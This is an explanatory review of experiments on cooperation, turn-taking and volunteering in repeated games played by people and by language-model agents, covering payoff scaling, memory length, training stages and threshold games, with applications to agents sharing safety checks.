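Przepiorka, Bouman and de Kwaadsteniet (2021), in *The emergence of conventions in the repeated volunteer's dilemma*, had 64 groups of three play 48 rounds each. Participants were told only that there would be between 30 and 60 rounds. In each round, every member of a group received 80 cents if at least one of them volunteered. Volunteering cost 50 cents, except that in half of the groups it cost one member only 30. After each round, everyone learned what the others had chosen.

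In the equilibrium for a single encounter with equal costs, each member volunteers 21 per cent of the time, nobody volunteers in 49 per cent of rounds, and the average payoff is 30 cents. Perfect turn-taking would raise that average to 63 cents. Przepiorka and colleagues counted a round as turn-taking only if it belonged to an unbroken run of at least three rounds in which each member volunteered alone in a regular order.

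| Share of rounds | All three take turns | Two take turns | One member does all the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Equal costs** | 34% | 3% | 6% |
| **One member has a lower cost** | 7% | 6% | 30% |

Turn-taking was by far the most common pattern when costs were equal, but more than half of the rounds fit none of these patterns. Volunteers may still have done the task in many of those rounds, since the measure excludes rounds with two volunteers as well as rounds with none.

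Przepiorka and colleagues expected generous people to take turns more, because taking turns divides the payoffs equally. Before the game, they had each participant divide money with a stranger in six different ways, then grouped people with similar scores. The more generous groups took turns less. A follow-up analysis suggests that their members were too eager to volunteer, which made it harder to take turns. In the fifth round, the estimated chance of more than one volunteer was 32 per cent for a fairly generous group and 23 per cent for a fairly selfish one. Between the fifth round and the forty-fifth, turn-taking rose from 13 to 29 per cent in the generous group and from 14 to 42 per cent in the selfish one. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, so it needs confirmation.

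The slow rise may also help explain why the Lausanne results contain no sign of turn-taking. Those games ended after 12 rounds, and by that round even the more selfish groups in the later experiment had only begun to settle into a pattern. The incentives also differed, since a second volunteer in the groups of three wasted 50 cents, while a second worker in the Lausanne game took on half of the cost.

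When costs were unequal and one member could volunteer for only 30 cents, that member often did all the work instead of taking turns, earning 50 cents per round while the others earned 80. Turn-taking would have given the same member an average of 70 cents but lowered the group's total. In a second experiment, Przepiorka and colleagues tested whether groups would also rely on one member who stood out for a reason other than cost. They found that one member regularly did all the work only when that member had a lower cost than the rest.

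Pairs with unequal costs followed less regular patterns. Kloosterman and Mago found that the player with the lower cost was more likely to volunteer, but when the same player had the lower cost in every round, behavior varied widely between pairs. When the lower cost was assigned at random each round, a pair could share the work fairly if whoever had the lower cost always volunteered. Pairs did this less consistently than the researchers had predicted.

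The size of the differences appears to matter. *Which way to cooperate* describes a related two-player experiment in which taking an opportunity benefits one player and harms the other, and its value to each player varies from round to round. Cooperative players in the experiment alternated when the values were similar. When the values varied widely, they took an opportunity only if it was worth a lot to them. For agents A and B, the equivalent would be to alternate if every release takes about the same effort to check, and otherwise for each agent to skip only the checks that would take it the most effort.

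## Language-model agents in two-player games

When language models play a repeated game, researchers add the result of each round to the next prompt, so a model can react to what its partner did. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues tested models on 144 games in which two players each have two options. The study came out in 2025 but used models from 2022 and 2023: OpenAI's GPT-4, text-davinci-003 and text-davinci-002, Anthropic's Claude 2, and Meta's Llama 2 70B. Models played one another and copies of themselves for ten rounds, a number stated in the prompt.

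A model's score is the points it earned divided by the most it could have earned if both players had always made the choices best for that model. The next table shows the scores for three of the six families of games.

| Family | GPT-4 | text-davinci-003 | text-davinci-002 | Claude 2 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Win–win** (one outcome suits both players) | 0.992 | 0.972 | 0.988 | 0.878 | 0.915 |
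| **Prisoner's Dilemma family** | 0.871 | 0.841 | 0.807 | 0.838 | 0.731 |
| **Biased** (players should match, but prefer different options) | 0.798 | 0.761 | 0.629 | 0.794 | 0.632 |

Akata and colleagues conclude that the models do well where self-interest is enough and poorly where players must coordinate. The round-by-round choices are better evidence for this than the scores, which support it only roughly because equally good play earns different scores in different games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they studied most closely, two players who always cooperate score 0.8 each, and a player can score 1 only by exploiting its partner in every round. In their main coordination game, perfect turn-taking scores 0.85.

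### One defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma

The closer study used payoffs of T = 10, R = 8, P = 5 and S = 0. GPT-4's partners included simple programs, one of which defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine.

| GPT-4's partner | Rounds in which GPT-4 defected | GPT-4's points | Partner's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 0 of 10 | 80 | 80 |
| Another copy of GPT-4 | 0 of 10 | 80 | 80 |
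| Always defects | 9 of 10 | 45 | 55 |
| Defects once, then cooperates | 9 of 10 | 90 | 10 |

These choices are consistent with permanent retaliation. Akata and colleagues call the model selfish and unforgiving. "Unforgiving" fits, but a purely selfish player would have exploited the program that always cooperated. Two selfish players who knew when the game would end would also have defected throughout, but two copies of GPT-4 cooperated to the end.

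GPT-4 earned 90 points by retaliating. If it had cooperated again from the second round, it would have earned 72, but its partner would have earned 82 instead of 10, raising the pair's total from 100 to 154.

When the prompt mentioned that the other player could make mistakes, GPT-4 started cooperating again after a defection. GPT-4 defected in every round when the prompt said that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate.

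GPT-4 reacted to its partner's moves, but it didn't change its behaviour in the last round or when the researchers varied the probability of another round. People usually cooperate more when they are likely to meet again.

### Taking turns

Akata and colleagues tested turn-taking in a game called the Battle of the Sexes. A couple want to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other ballet. If they go to the same event, the one who prefers it gets 10 points and the other gets 7. If they go to different events, both get 0.

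The game is closely related to Snowdrift. Call it "insisting" when a player chooses its own favourite and "giving way" when it chooses the other's. These are the payoffs to the player choosing the row:

| | The other gives way | The other insists |
|---|---|---|
| **Give way** | R = 0 | S = 7 |
| **Insist** | T = 10 | P = 0 |

As in Snowdrift, each player does best by doing the opposite of what the other does, and each would rather be the one who insists. But two players who both give way get nothing, whereas two drivers who both shovel in Snowdrift still get home. This makes coordination harder here, so a model that fails at it might do better in Snowdrift.

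People often solve the Battle of the Sexes by alternating between the two players' preferred options. GPT-4 played ten rounds against a program that did this, starting with GPT-4's preferred option. GPT-4 chose that option in every round, so the two matched in only five. Changing the payoffs, the labels and the story around the game didn't make GPT-4 alternate.

GPT-4 could recognise the pattern in the program's moves, but it didn't use this ability when choosing its own. When the researchers asked it to predict the program's next move, it was correct from the fifth round onwards, or from the third when it predicted the same moves as an observer of someone else's game.

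The researchers then had GPT-4 predict its partner's move before choosing its own, which they call "social chain-of-thought" prompting. GPT-4 began alternating in the fifth round, and the share of rounds in which the two matched rose from 50 to 80 per cent. But the gain depended on which player GPT-4 was. When the alternating program was player 1 and GPT-4 was player 2, the new prompt lowered the share from 50 to 30 per cent.

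Two copies of GPT-4 matched in 60 per cent of rounds without the prediction step and in every round with it. But they chose player 1's favourite every time instead of taking turns, so player 1 earned 100 points and player 2 earned 70. Agents A and B would be doing the equivalent if A checked every release and B checked none. The completion rate would be 100 per cent, but an operator that pays for A's checks might not accept this for long.

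The prompt also helped GPT-4 play with people. Akata and colleagues recruited 195 people online to play ten rounds of each game against GPT-4, with or without the prediction step. In the Battle of the Sexes, participants matched GPT-4's choice more often and scored higher when it used the prediction step. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, joint cooperation rose slightly, but participants' scores didn't change significantly.

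### Snowdrift and the Prisoner's Dilemma with the same model

In *NetworkGames*, Qiu (2025) had Llama-3.2-3B, a small, openly released model from Meta, play both games. Each agent's prompt assigned it one of the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types and told it its partner's type. Every type played every other type and itself for 20 rounds, and each pairing was repeated ten times.

In both games T was 5 and R was 3. The payoffs differed only in P and S, which were 1 and 0 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 0 and 1 in Snowdrift.

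Agents cooperated 49.0 per cent of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 52.8 per cent in Snowdrift. Qiu also reports average payoffs, and together with the cooperation rates these determine how often both agents, one agent or neither cooperated:

| | Cooperation rate | Both cooperate | One cooperates | Neither cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | 49% | 30% | 38% | 32% |
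| **Snowdrift game** | 53% | 33% | 39% | 28% |
| **Snowdrift, if choices were independent** | 53% | 28% | 50% | 22% |

At least one agent worked in 72 per cent of Snowdrift rounds. The figure for the students in Lausanne was 73 per cent, although they worked slightly less often and had different payoffs. The agents made the same choice as their partners more often than chance would predict, a disadvantage in a game that rewards doing the opposite, while the students did so about as often as chance would predict. If the agents had chosen independently, the same amount of work would have covered 78 per cent of rounds, and if they had taken turns, it could have covered all of them.

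Agents still worked more often than they would in the equilibrium for a single encounter. In that equilibrium, with these payoffs, each agent works a third of the time and the task gets done in 56 per cent of rounds.

The difference of about 4 percentage points between the games is small compared with the effect of the personality prompts. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents with "Feeling" personalities cooperated 76 per cent of the time and those with "Thinking" personalities 22 per cent. When Qiu removed all personality information, cooperation fell to 7 per cent. The overall rates of around 50 per cent therefore depend heavily on the mix of personalities Qiu chose.

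Thinking types earned more than Feeling types in the Prisoner's Dilemma (45.5 points to 41.2 over 20 rounds), but the difference in Snowdrift wasn't statistically significant. The payoffs may explain this. When both agents stay idle, each gets 1 point per round in the Prisoner's Dilemma and nothing in Snowdrift, so agents that seldom work do worse against each other in Snowdrift.

The cooperation rate in the Prisoner's Dilemma was 49 per cent with or without the record of earlier rounds. Qiu concludes that the agents acted mainly on their assigned personalities rather than on what their partners had done. Agents that ignore earlier rounds can't take turns, because they can't tell whose turn it is.

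Qiu also placed 50 agents on networks where each played separate two-player games with its neighbours. In evolutionary models, tight clusters of neighbours protect cooperators in the Prisoner's Dilemma but often hurt them in Snowdrift. With the language models, clustering seemed to help cooperators in both games. On a regular network, the payoffs imply that at least one agent worked in 93 per cent of Snowdrift encounters, compared with 84 per cent after Qiu rewired many of the links at random. This is probably because each prompt included the share of neighbours who had cooperated. Without that information, cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell by a third or more on every network, and the differences between networks almost disappeared. The agents apparently followed local custom, which evolutionary models don't include.

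Two other small models, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-3, cooperated less overall than Llama in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The Snowdrift result comes from Llama alone.

### Models and people across 121 games

Many payoff tables are a stronger test than two because they show which payoffs a model responds to. In *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments in game theory*, Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025) gave three small, openly released models the same games that more than 500 people had played at a games festival in Barcelona in 2014. R was always 10 and P always 5. S ranged from 0 to 10 and T from 5 to 15, giving 121 games that include the Prisoner's Dilemma, Snowdrift, the Assurance game and games without a dilemma. Each encounter lasted one round, and the models had no assigned personalities.

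| | Average cooperation | Correlation with people | Correlation with equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 48% | | 0.78 |
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | 40% | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| **Mistral-7B** | 72% | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | 57% | 0.79 | 0.93 |

Of the models, Llama had the cooperation rates that correlated most strongly with people's across the games, more strongly than the equilibrium rates did. Qwen's rates correlated most strongly with the equilibrium rates.

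Cera Palatsi and colleagues give these figures for the whole set of games and describe the separate regions in words. People cooperated slightly less in the Prisoner's Dilemma than in most of the other games. Llama and Mistral both cooperated less wherever T was greater than R, which is the case in both the Prisoner's Dilemma and Snowdrift. Those two games differ in whether S is greater than P, and this appears to have made little difference to Mistral's behaviour. Llama cooperated more as S rose, but without the smooth changes that the mixed equilibrium predicts for Snowdrift.

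A model that bases its choice only on the temptation to defect will treat a shared safety check as if it benefited only its partner. It will leave the check to its partner even when doing it alone would be worth the effort.

Many people also overlook this difference. The team that ran the festival experiment sorted participants into five types, each with a simple rule:

| Type | Share of people | Cooperates if | In the Prisoner's Dilemma | In Snowdrift |
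|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Optimist** | 20% | R > T | Defects | Defects |
| **Pessimist** | 21% | S > P | Defects | Cooperates |
| **Envious** | 30% | S ≥ T | Defects | Defects |
| **Trustful** | 17% | Always | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| **Undefined** | 12% | At random | Half the time | Half the time |

Only the pessimists, about a fifth of participants, treat the two games differently. If each participant followed their own rule exactly, 23 per cent would cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 44 per cent in Snowdrift.

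When the researchers asked Llama for a one-word answer, its choices looked almost random. They resembled people's choices only after the researchers had the model reason through the four outcomes and used Qwen to filter out answers with faulty logic. The researchers selected the versions of the prompt and filter that produced the most cooperation in games where cooperating was the only sensible choice, which may have favoured some patterns in the other games too. Answers failed the filter more often when S and T were both high, as they are in Snowdrift. Up to a quarter of the answers for a game bypassed the filter, so the results are least reliable for games like Snowdrift, which matter most for shared tasks.

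The one-word result may also help explain why GPT-4 failed to take turns, since Akata and colleagues limited each model's choice to a single token, roughly one short word. The prediction step may have helped partly by letting GPT-4 reason before choosing.

### Multiplying every payoff

Multiplying every payoff in a game by the same positive number only changes the units, so an agent that maximises its expected payoff should behave as before. In the original example, A averages 2 + p points by checking and 5p by staying idle, where p is the probability that B checks. Multiplying every payoff by 100 gives 200 + 100p and 500p. A's best response to each p is unchanged, and the two options still have equal average payoffs when p is one half. The continuation probabilities needed to sustain cooperation don't change either, because they are ratios of payoff differences.

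The argument assumes that only the payoffs affect the agent's choice. Suppose the agent also counts defecting against a partner as a loss of 10 points, however large the payoffs are. It will cooperate if defecting would gain it 2 points, but defect if all payoffs are multiplied by 10 and the gain becomes 20. Such agents should therefore cooperate less as payoffs grow.

Some experiments with people fit that prediction. In a 2016 study by Yamagishi and colleagues, 162 Japanese students played one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas for stakes of 100, 200 and 400 yen, and cooperated less when the stakes were higher. *Homo-Silicus* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2024) gave the same task to 400 simulated students for each of three language models that have since been replaced.

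| Stake | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 yen | 53% | 8% | 57% |
| 200 yen | 60% | 9% | 60% |
| 400 yen | 64% | 7% | 65% |

None of the models reproduced the human decline. Each simulated student played for all three stakes in a single conversation, and cooperation was highest in the first game and lowest in the last, whatever the order. Polachek and colleagues conclude that the order of the games influenced the models more than the stakes did. GPT-4 also cooperated far less than in Akata and colleagues' ten-round game, where two copies of it cooperated fully. Repetition, the wording or the version of the model could explain the difference.

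Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, ran a much larger test, with newer models and 200,000 decisions in total. They scaled the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma by ten different factors, from 0.01 to 1,000. Each model played ten-round games against a copy of itself in five languages, and the prompt included the number of rounds. The payoffs were penalties to minimise: 0 for defecting alone, 2 each for joint cooperation, 6 each for joint defection and 10 for cooperating alone.

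| Model | Lowest cooperation rate | Highest cooperation rate | As the payoffs grew, cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 37% | 45% | dipped, then recovered |
| **GPT-5.4 Nano** | 44% | 68% | rose, then levelled off |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 68% | 87% | stayed high |
| **Qwen3 235B** | 40% | 49% | fell slightly |
| **Grok 4.20** | 27% | 91% | rose from mostly defecting to mostly cooperating |

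Chance is very unlikely to explain any of these ranges. A fixed reluctance to defect can't explain the results for Grok or GPT either, because it would make cooperation fall as payoffs grew. The largest changes came at the smallest payoffs, where the penalties were fractions such as 0.02 and 0.1. Models may handle small decimals differently from whole numbers, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of a number's size from the effect of how it is written.

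Either cause would be a problem for an operator. A prompt can give the cost of a safety check as 0.03 dollars or as 3 cents. The choice is the same, but an agent might run the check more often with one wording than with the other. It would be worth testing an agent with both wordings before relying on it.

The effect also varied with language. Within each model, the gap between the highest and lowest cooperation rates was about twice as wide in some languages as in others. The prompts may explain part of this variation, because the Arabic and Chinese versions described the payoffs as penalties but told the model to maximise its reward.

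Averaging the five models would hide most of the effect, because some became more cooperative where others became less so. The average cooperation rate varied by only 15 percentage points across the ten scales, while Grok's varied by 64. A claim about how cooperative "language models" are, if based on the average, can therefore be wrong about every one of the five.

### Instructions to be cooperative or selfish

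Each agent in this experiment also received a one-line instruction that it was either cooperative or selfish. The next table gives the cooperation rate of agents with the cooperative instruction minus that of agents with the selfish one.

| Model | Payoffs multiplied by 0.01 or 0.1 | Payoffs multiplied by 0.25 or more |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | −22 points | +21 points |
| **GPT-5.4 Nano** | −14 points | +2 points |
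| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | −46 points | +22 points |
| **Qwen3 235B** | −91 points | −68 points |
| **Grok 4.20** | −44 points | −30 points |

With the smallest payoffs, all five models cooperated more when told they were selfish. Qwen and Grok did so with larger payoffs as well. Han and colleagues don't identify the cause. The setting may have contributed, since the prompt describes a criminal interrogation and the models could have taken "cooperative" to mean helping the police, which isn't what the researchers intended. Whatever the cause, an operator can't assume that telling an agent to be cooperative will make it do its share of a task.

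The overall cooperation rates are harder to interpret because half of the agents had been told they were selfish. As with Qiu's personality types, a different mix of instructions would have produced different averages.

### What strategies the models follow

Two agents with the same cooperation rate may respond differently to a partner that stops working. Han and colleagues compared each ten-round game with four simple strategies: always cooperating, always defecting, Tit-for-Tat and Pavlov. Most games matched none of them exactly. A trained classifier assigned each of these games to the strategy it most resembled, labelling many of them Tit-for-Tat or Pavlov. About 95 per cent of all Tit-for-Tat labels and 97 per cent of all Pavlov labels came from these inexact matches.

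The theory of Tit-for-Tat therefore does not reliably predict how such a model handles errors. A further analysis found that an agent's next move generally depended more on its own previous move than on its partner's. This agrees with Qiu's finding that removing the history changed little, and suggests that the threat of retaliation may influence these models less than the theory assumes.

GPT-4's permanent retaliation in the earlier experiment is a clear exception. Han and colleagues' results don't show whether newer models behave the same way, because permanent retaliation isn't one of their four strategies. If two agents use it and neither defects first, they make the same moves as two agents that always cooperate. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to introduce a defection, as Akata and colleagues did.

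Turn-taking also needs a direct test on newer models. The most recent models in these five studies, those tested by Han and colleagues, played only the Prisoner's Dilemma. The findings on turn-taking come from GPT-4, and those on Snowdrift come from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which are much less capable than the systems companies now deploy as agents.

### Famous games

The Prisoner's Dilemma appears in many textbooks and articles, and language models learn from such text. A model may recognise the game and repeat a familiar answer without working through the payoffs. This problem, often called contamination, makes comparisons between games less certain. Snowdrift is less famous, so a model could behave differently in the two games because its training data contains more about the Prisoner's Dilemma.

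While preparing their prompts, Cera Palatsi and colleagues saw signs that words such as "opponent", "cooperate" and "strategies" led the models to recall standard scenarios instead of considering the payoffs in the prompt. They replaced these words with neutral ones and named the options A and B. Akata and colleagues also used neutral labels, the letters F and J, and found similar behaviour when they changed the labels and the story. Han and colleagues gave the options neutral names but kept the criminal interrogation, the best-known version of the story.

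Neutral wording only partly solves the problem, because a model can still recognise the pattern of payoffs. Cera Palatsi and colleagues give two reasons to think their models weren't simply recalling the original experiment. Models trained on similar text behaved very differently, and Llama's pattern continued in 320 additional games that the festival participants had never played. These reasons don't rule out general habits learned from text about games, such as defecting whenever T is greater than R.

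Multiplying the payoffs should not change the answer of a model that has recognised the game and is repeating a standard answer, or of one that has worked out the best response. It changed the answers of all five of Han and colleagues' models. Memory may still have influenced their choices, but the numbers in the prompt clearly did too, in a way that neither recall nor calculating the payoffs explains.

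## Groups of language-model agents

When more than two agents share a task, it may need work from one of them, several or all. In *CoopShift*, Liu and colleagues compared such tasks by having 21 small models play seven games with 84 sets of payoffs. Each model played only with copies of itself, mostly in groups of three. Before each choice, the prompt listed up to 2 past rounds in some games and up to 40 in others.

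The models come from seven families, each at three stages of training. A pretrained model has learned only to continue text. An instruction-tuned model has also learned from example answers to requests. A preference- or reward-optimised model has been trained further to give answers that people prefer or that score well on some measure. AI assistants have normally been through all three stages, so the results for optimised models matter most here.

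### Cooperation in different games

The next table gives cooperation rates with 40 visible rounds, averaged over the seven families. The first figure in each cell is for the payoffs that favour cooperation most, and the second is for those that favour it least.

| Game | Cooperating means | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Assurance** | Joining a project that pays only if enough others join | 87%, 87% | 81%, 75% | 85%, 76% |
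| **Volunteer's Dilemma** | Supplying a benefit for everyone | 81%, 70% | 52%, 42% | 46%, 34% |
| **Public goods** | Paying into a pool that everyone shares | 60%, 57% | 43%, 34% | 42%, 31% |
| **Common resource** | Taking less from a shared stock | 68%, 66% | 31%, 27% | 24%, 20% |
| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | Paying to benefit the other two agents | 54%, 54% | 16%, 13% | 12%, 9% |

The optimised models cooperate most in the Assurance game, although their cooperation rate dips to 70 per cent at one intermediate payoff. They cooperate least in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where an agent that bears the cost gets none of the benefit. The theory of single encounters predicts roughly this order. The games also differ in wording and payoff size, so payoff structure may not be the only cause of these differences.

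Repeating the game should have made much more cooperation possible. In this Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent gives up c so that each of the other two gains b. The threat of permanent retaliation can sustain full cooperation if the continuation probability is at least c/(2b), which ranges from 0.42 to 0.91 across the tested payoffs. The probability in the prompts was 0.99, but the optimised models cooperated only about a tenth of the time.

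The pretrained models are a doubtful baseline for judging whether training removes a natural willingness to cooperate, because their cooperation rates hardly respond to payoffs in most games. The pretrained SmolLM2 model cooperated at least 99 per cent of the time in all five games, whatever the payoffs. In the Traveler's Dilemma, where two players each claim an amount and the lower claimant earns a bonus, the same model nearly always made the lowest, least cooperative claims. A fixed preference for one answer label could produce both results.

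The averages also combine very different results from different model families. In the public goods game with the most favourable payoffs, the optimised model from the DeepSeekMath family contributed 4 per cent of the time, and the one from the Zephyr family contributed 91 per cent of the time.

### From volunteering to completed tasks

In Diekmann's equilibrium for a three-player Volunteer's Dilemma played once, each agent volunteers with probability 1 − √(c/B), where c is the cost of volunteering and B is the benefit to each agent. The next table compares this prediction with the optimised models. Its last two columns are calculated from the volunteering rates.

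| Cost as a share of the benefit | Each agent volunteers, at equilibrium | Each agent volunteers, optimised models | Nobody volunteers, at equilibrium | Nobody volunteers, if the models choose independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 65% | 46% | 4% | 16% |
| 37.5% | 39% | 43% | 23% | 19% |
| 62.5% | 21% | 37% | 49% | 26% |
| 87.5% | 6% | 34% | 82% | 29% |

The predicted rate of volunteering falls by 58 percentage points as the cost rises, but the observed rate falls by only 12. The models volunteer less often than predicted when the cost is low and far more often than predicted when it is high.

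If agents chose independently at these rates, each would average 0.79B at the lowest cost, less than the 0.875B that any agent could guarantee itself by always volunteering. At the highest cost, the models volunteer more often than they would at equilibrium, which would raise each agent's average payoff from 0.125B to 0.41B.

With a volunteering rate of 34 per cent, three agents could complete every round by taking turns. If they chose independently, nobody would volunteer in 29 per cent of rounds, and two or three agents would volunteer in another 27 per cent, when one would have been enough. *CoopShift* does not report how often at least one agent volunteered, so the published rates could reflect either turn-taking or independent choices.

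The estimate of 29 per cent uses the average volunteering rate across all seven families. Calculating it separately for each family and then averaging gives 32 per cent. A group of DeepSeekMath's optimised models, which volunteered 12 per cent of the time at the highest cost, would leave the task undone in 68 per cent of rounds.

More volunteering can leave the group worse off. At the highest cost, the pretrained models volunteered 70 per cent of the time. If the agents chose independently, they would complete 97 per cent of rounds, but each would average 0.36B, less than the optimised models' 0.41B. The average would be lower because so many agents would bear the cost of a benefit that one could supply.

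The Assurance game has the opposite problem, because an agent that joins gets nothing if too few others join. Some versions need two of the three agents to join, and others need all three. If each agent joined 76 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a project that needed all three would succeed in only 45 per cent of rounds. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, where one volunteer is enough, agents that each volunteered independently 34 per cent of the time would succeed in 71 per cent of rounds.

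### The memory curse

An agent needs some record of earlier rounds to reward cooperation or punish defection, but Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *The Memory Curse* that a longer record often reduces cooperation. They tested seven openly released models in four games of up to 500 rounds, and varied the number of visible past rounds from 0 to 80. Cooperation fell as the record grew in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game.

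| Model and game | 2 rounds visible | 10 rounds visible | 80 rounds visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-OSS-20B, Prisoner's Dilemma** | 92% | 23% | 21% |
| **GPT-OSS-120B, public goods** | 75% | 23% | 4% |
| **GPT-OSS-120B, Prisoner's Dilemma** | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **Llama-3.3-70B, public goods** | 100% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-OSS-120B was vulnerable in one game but not in another. Removing the history altogether did not solve the problem. Without it, five of the seven models contributed less than 10 per cent of the time in the public goods game.

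The proposed explanation is a feedback loop. One agent defects, perhaps by chance, and its partner defects in response. Both defections then appear in the next prompt, where they give each agent a reason to defect again. The first defection soon drops out of the prompt when only 2 rounds are visible, but when 80 are visible it remains there along with every retaliation that followed.

The researchers tested whether the record's contents or its length caused the decline. They used the Trust Game, in which one player decides whether to invest and another decides whether to return part of the proceeds. They kept 80 rounds in the prompt but replaced 78 with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested this way, so the prompt's length can't account for most of the decline. An operator could hardly replace a record of skipped safety checks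 in the same way, because it needs that record to find out which agents are skipping them.

Another test mixed agents that saw a record of 80 rounds with agents that saw a record of 2. The agents with the longer record cooperated less. The gap was 28 percentage points for Llama-4-Scout in the Trust Game and 33 points for GPT-OSS-20B in a public goods game where two agents with long records played with one that had a short record.

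The researchers also examined the reasons the models wrote before choosing. As the record grew, words about trust and mutual benefit became rarer, while words about risk and betrayal stayed about as common. They retrained one of the vulnerable models, Mistral-7B, on examples of reasoning about long-term consequences, all taken from the public goods game. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation rate in that game rose from 50 to almost 100 per cent. In the Trust Game, which it had not trained on, the rate rose from 35 to 100 per cent.

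The researchers selected the training examples for their style of reasoning, but 98 per cent of the examples ended in cooperation, so the model may have improved simply by learning to cooperate. The results also do not show whether the retrained model would stop cooperating with a partner that never cooperated, because it played against copies of itself.

### How training changes the response to history

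*CoopShift* compares models at three stages of training to find where the same problem appears. Averaged over six games, extending the visible record from 2 rounds to 40 lowered cooperation by 1 percentage point in pretrained models, 8 points in instruction-tuned models and 11 points in optimised models. At both later stages, the longer record lowered cooperation in all seven model families, and in six of them the drop was larger than in the pretrained model. The exception was InternLM2, where cooperation fell by 8 points in the pretrained model and by 2 to 3 points in the later versions.

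Most of the average difference is already present after instruction tuning. With only seven families, the additional decline of 3 points in optimised models could be due to chance. The earlier doubt about pretrained models also applies to this comparison, because a model that doesn't use its prompt can't be affected by a longer record in it.

Liu and colleagues suggest that training may make models quicker to withdraw cooperation or slower to resume it. This is hard to test in ordinary games, because a less cooperative model also creates a worse record for its copies to read. The researchers therefore saved records from public goods games and asked models for a single new decision, with the record either visible or hidden. When the prompt said that the game would probably continue, showing the record lowered contributions by 16 points in instruction-tuned models and 22 points in optimised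 ones.

Showing the record also lowered contributions by 16 and 12 points when the prompt said that this was the last round. No future reward or punishment was possible, so the models can't have been using the record to plan for later rounds. They seem to have followed the behaviour they saw. Hiding the record also shortened the prompt, which may account for part of the difference.

A lower cooperation rate reduces the group's total payoff in the public goods game and the Prisoner's Dilemma, because each contribution adds to that total. In both games, the longer record reduced the average earnings of instruction-tuned and optimised models. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, a lower rate could also mean that agents had stopped duplicating one another's work. Three agents can take turns if they see the last two rounds, since the agent that volunteered in neither round goes next. A 40-round record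 might make turn-taking easier to notice, but the published averages don't show whether any group did it.

Testing models only on single decisions would have missed part of the problem. Optimised models volunteered 3 percentage points more often than instruction-tuned ones in one-off Volunteer's Dilemmas, but 7 percentage points less often in repeated games with 40 visible rounds. The change was in the same direction in all seven model families.

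Later training can raise cooperation again. The researchers followed one family, Nemotron-Cascade, through four further stages of training. Training it to follow precise instructions raised its average cooperation rate across six games from 39 to 56 per cent when 40 rounds were visible. After the final stage, which trained it to repair software, the rate was 54 per cent, the same as in the pretrained model. But extending the record lowered the final model's rate by 10 percentage points, compared with 6 for the pretrained model. Two models that cooperate equally in one setting can thus differ in another.

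### Does reasoning help?

Some models reason at length in writing before they answer. This could help an agent see that others need its help with a shared task, or that it can benefit by leaving the work to them. Piedrahita and colleagues tested such models in public goods games in 2025, and Li and Shirado published a related study the same year. According to Liu and colleagues, both studies found that reasoning models can cooperate less than other models, favouring choices that benefit the individual and harm the group.

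*The Memory Curse* compares the two conditions more directly by testing the same models with and without written reasoning. A long record generally did less damage when the models were asked only for a decision. The largest difference was in Llama-3.3-70B. In the game where reasoning did the most harm, it cooperated 100 per cent of the time without written reasoning and 7 per cent with it. The researchers observed that models often listed past defections in their written reasoning, which may have made retaliation easier to justify. The 7 per cent figure is an extreme case, since in three of the four games the same model cooperated every time even when it reasoned in writing and saw 80 rounds.

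These results come from games where contributing usually helps the group, so they don't show that reasoning would also harm performance on a task that needs only one worker. GPT-4 coordinated better in the Battle of the Sexes when it first predicted its partner's move. Reasoning could also help in a Volunteer's Dilemma, where an agent has to work out whether anybody else will act.

### Groups that must reach a target

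Suppose six agents each have to read part of a log, and an attack gets through if too much of the log goes unread. The group has to reach a target, so an agent's effort may be wasted if the others fall short. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) studied such a game in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, using five commercially available or openly released models.

Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120 units, all players keep what they have left. If it doesn't, a disaster destroys everyone's remaining units with probability p. An equal share of the target is 20 units, or 2 per round.

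If a group reaches the target exactly, its players keep 20 units each on average. If nobody contributes, each player expects to keep 40(1 − p). These amounts are equal when p is one half, so the group does better by reaching the target when p is higher and by contributing nothing when p is lower. Everyone contributing nothing is still an equilibrium at higher risks, because one player can't reach the target alone.

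Huynh and colleagues first had six copies of each model play at 11 levels of risk from 0 to 100 per cent.

| Model | Average contribution per player when there is no risk | Games that reached the target | Share of the best possible payoff lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 20.9 | 98% | 26% |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 20.0 | 100% | 21% |
| **GPT-5.6 Luna** | 0.0 | 70% | 25% |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 18.0 | 2% | 57% |
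| **Grok 4.20** | 37.4 | 100% | 80% |

Qwen's agents contributed about 90 per cent of what the group needed but almost never reached the target. They gave 2 units round after round, then nearly all gave nothing in the last round. Grok's agents always reached the target but kept contributing afterwards, which benefited nobody. Grok's groups succeeded as often as Gemini's but kept far less of their money.

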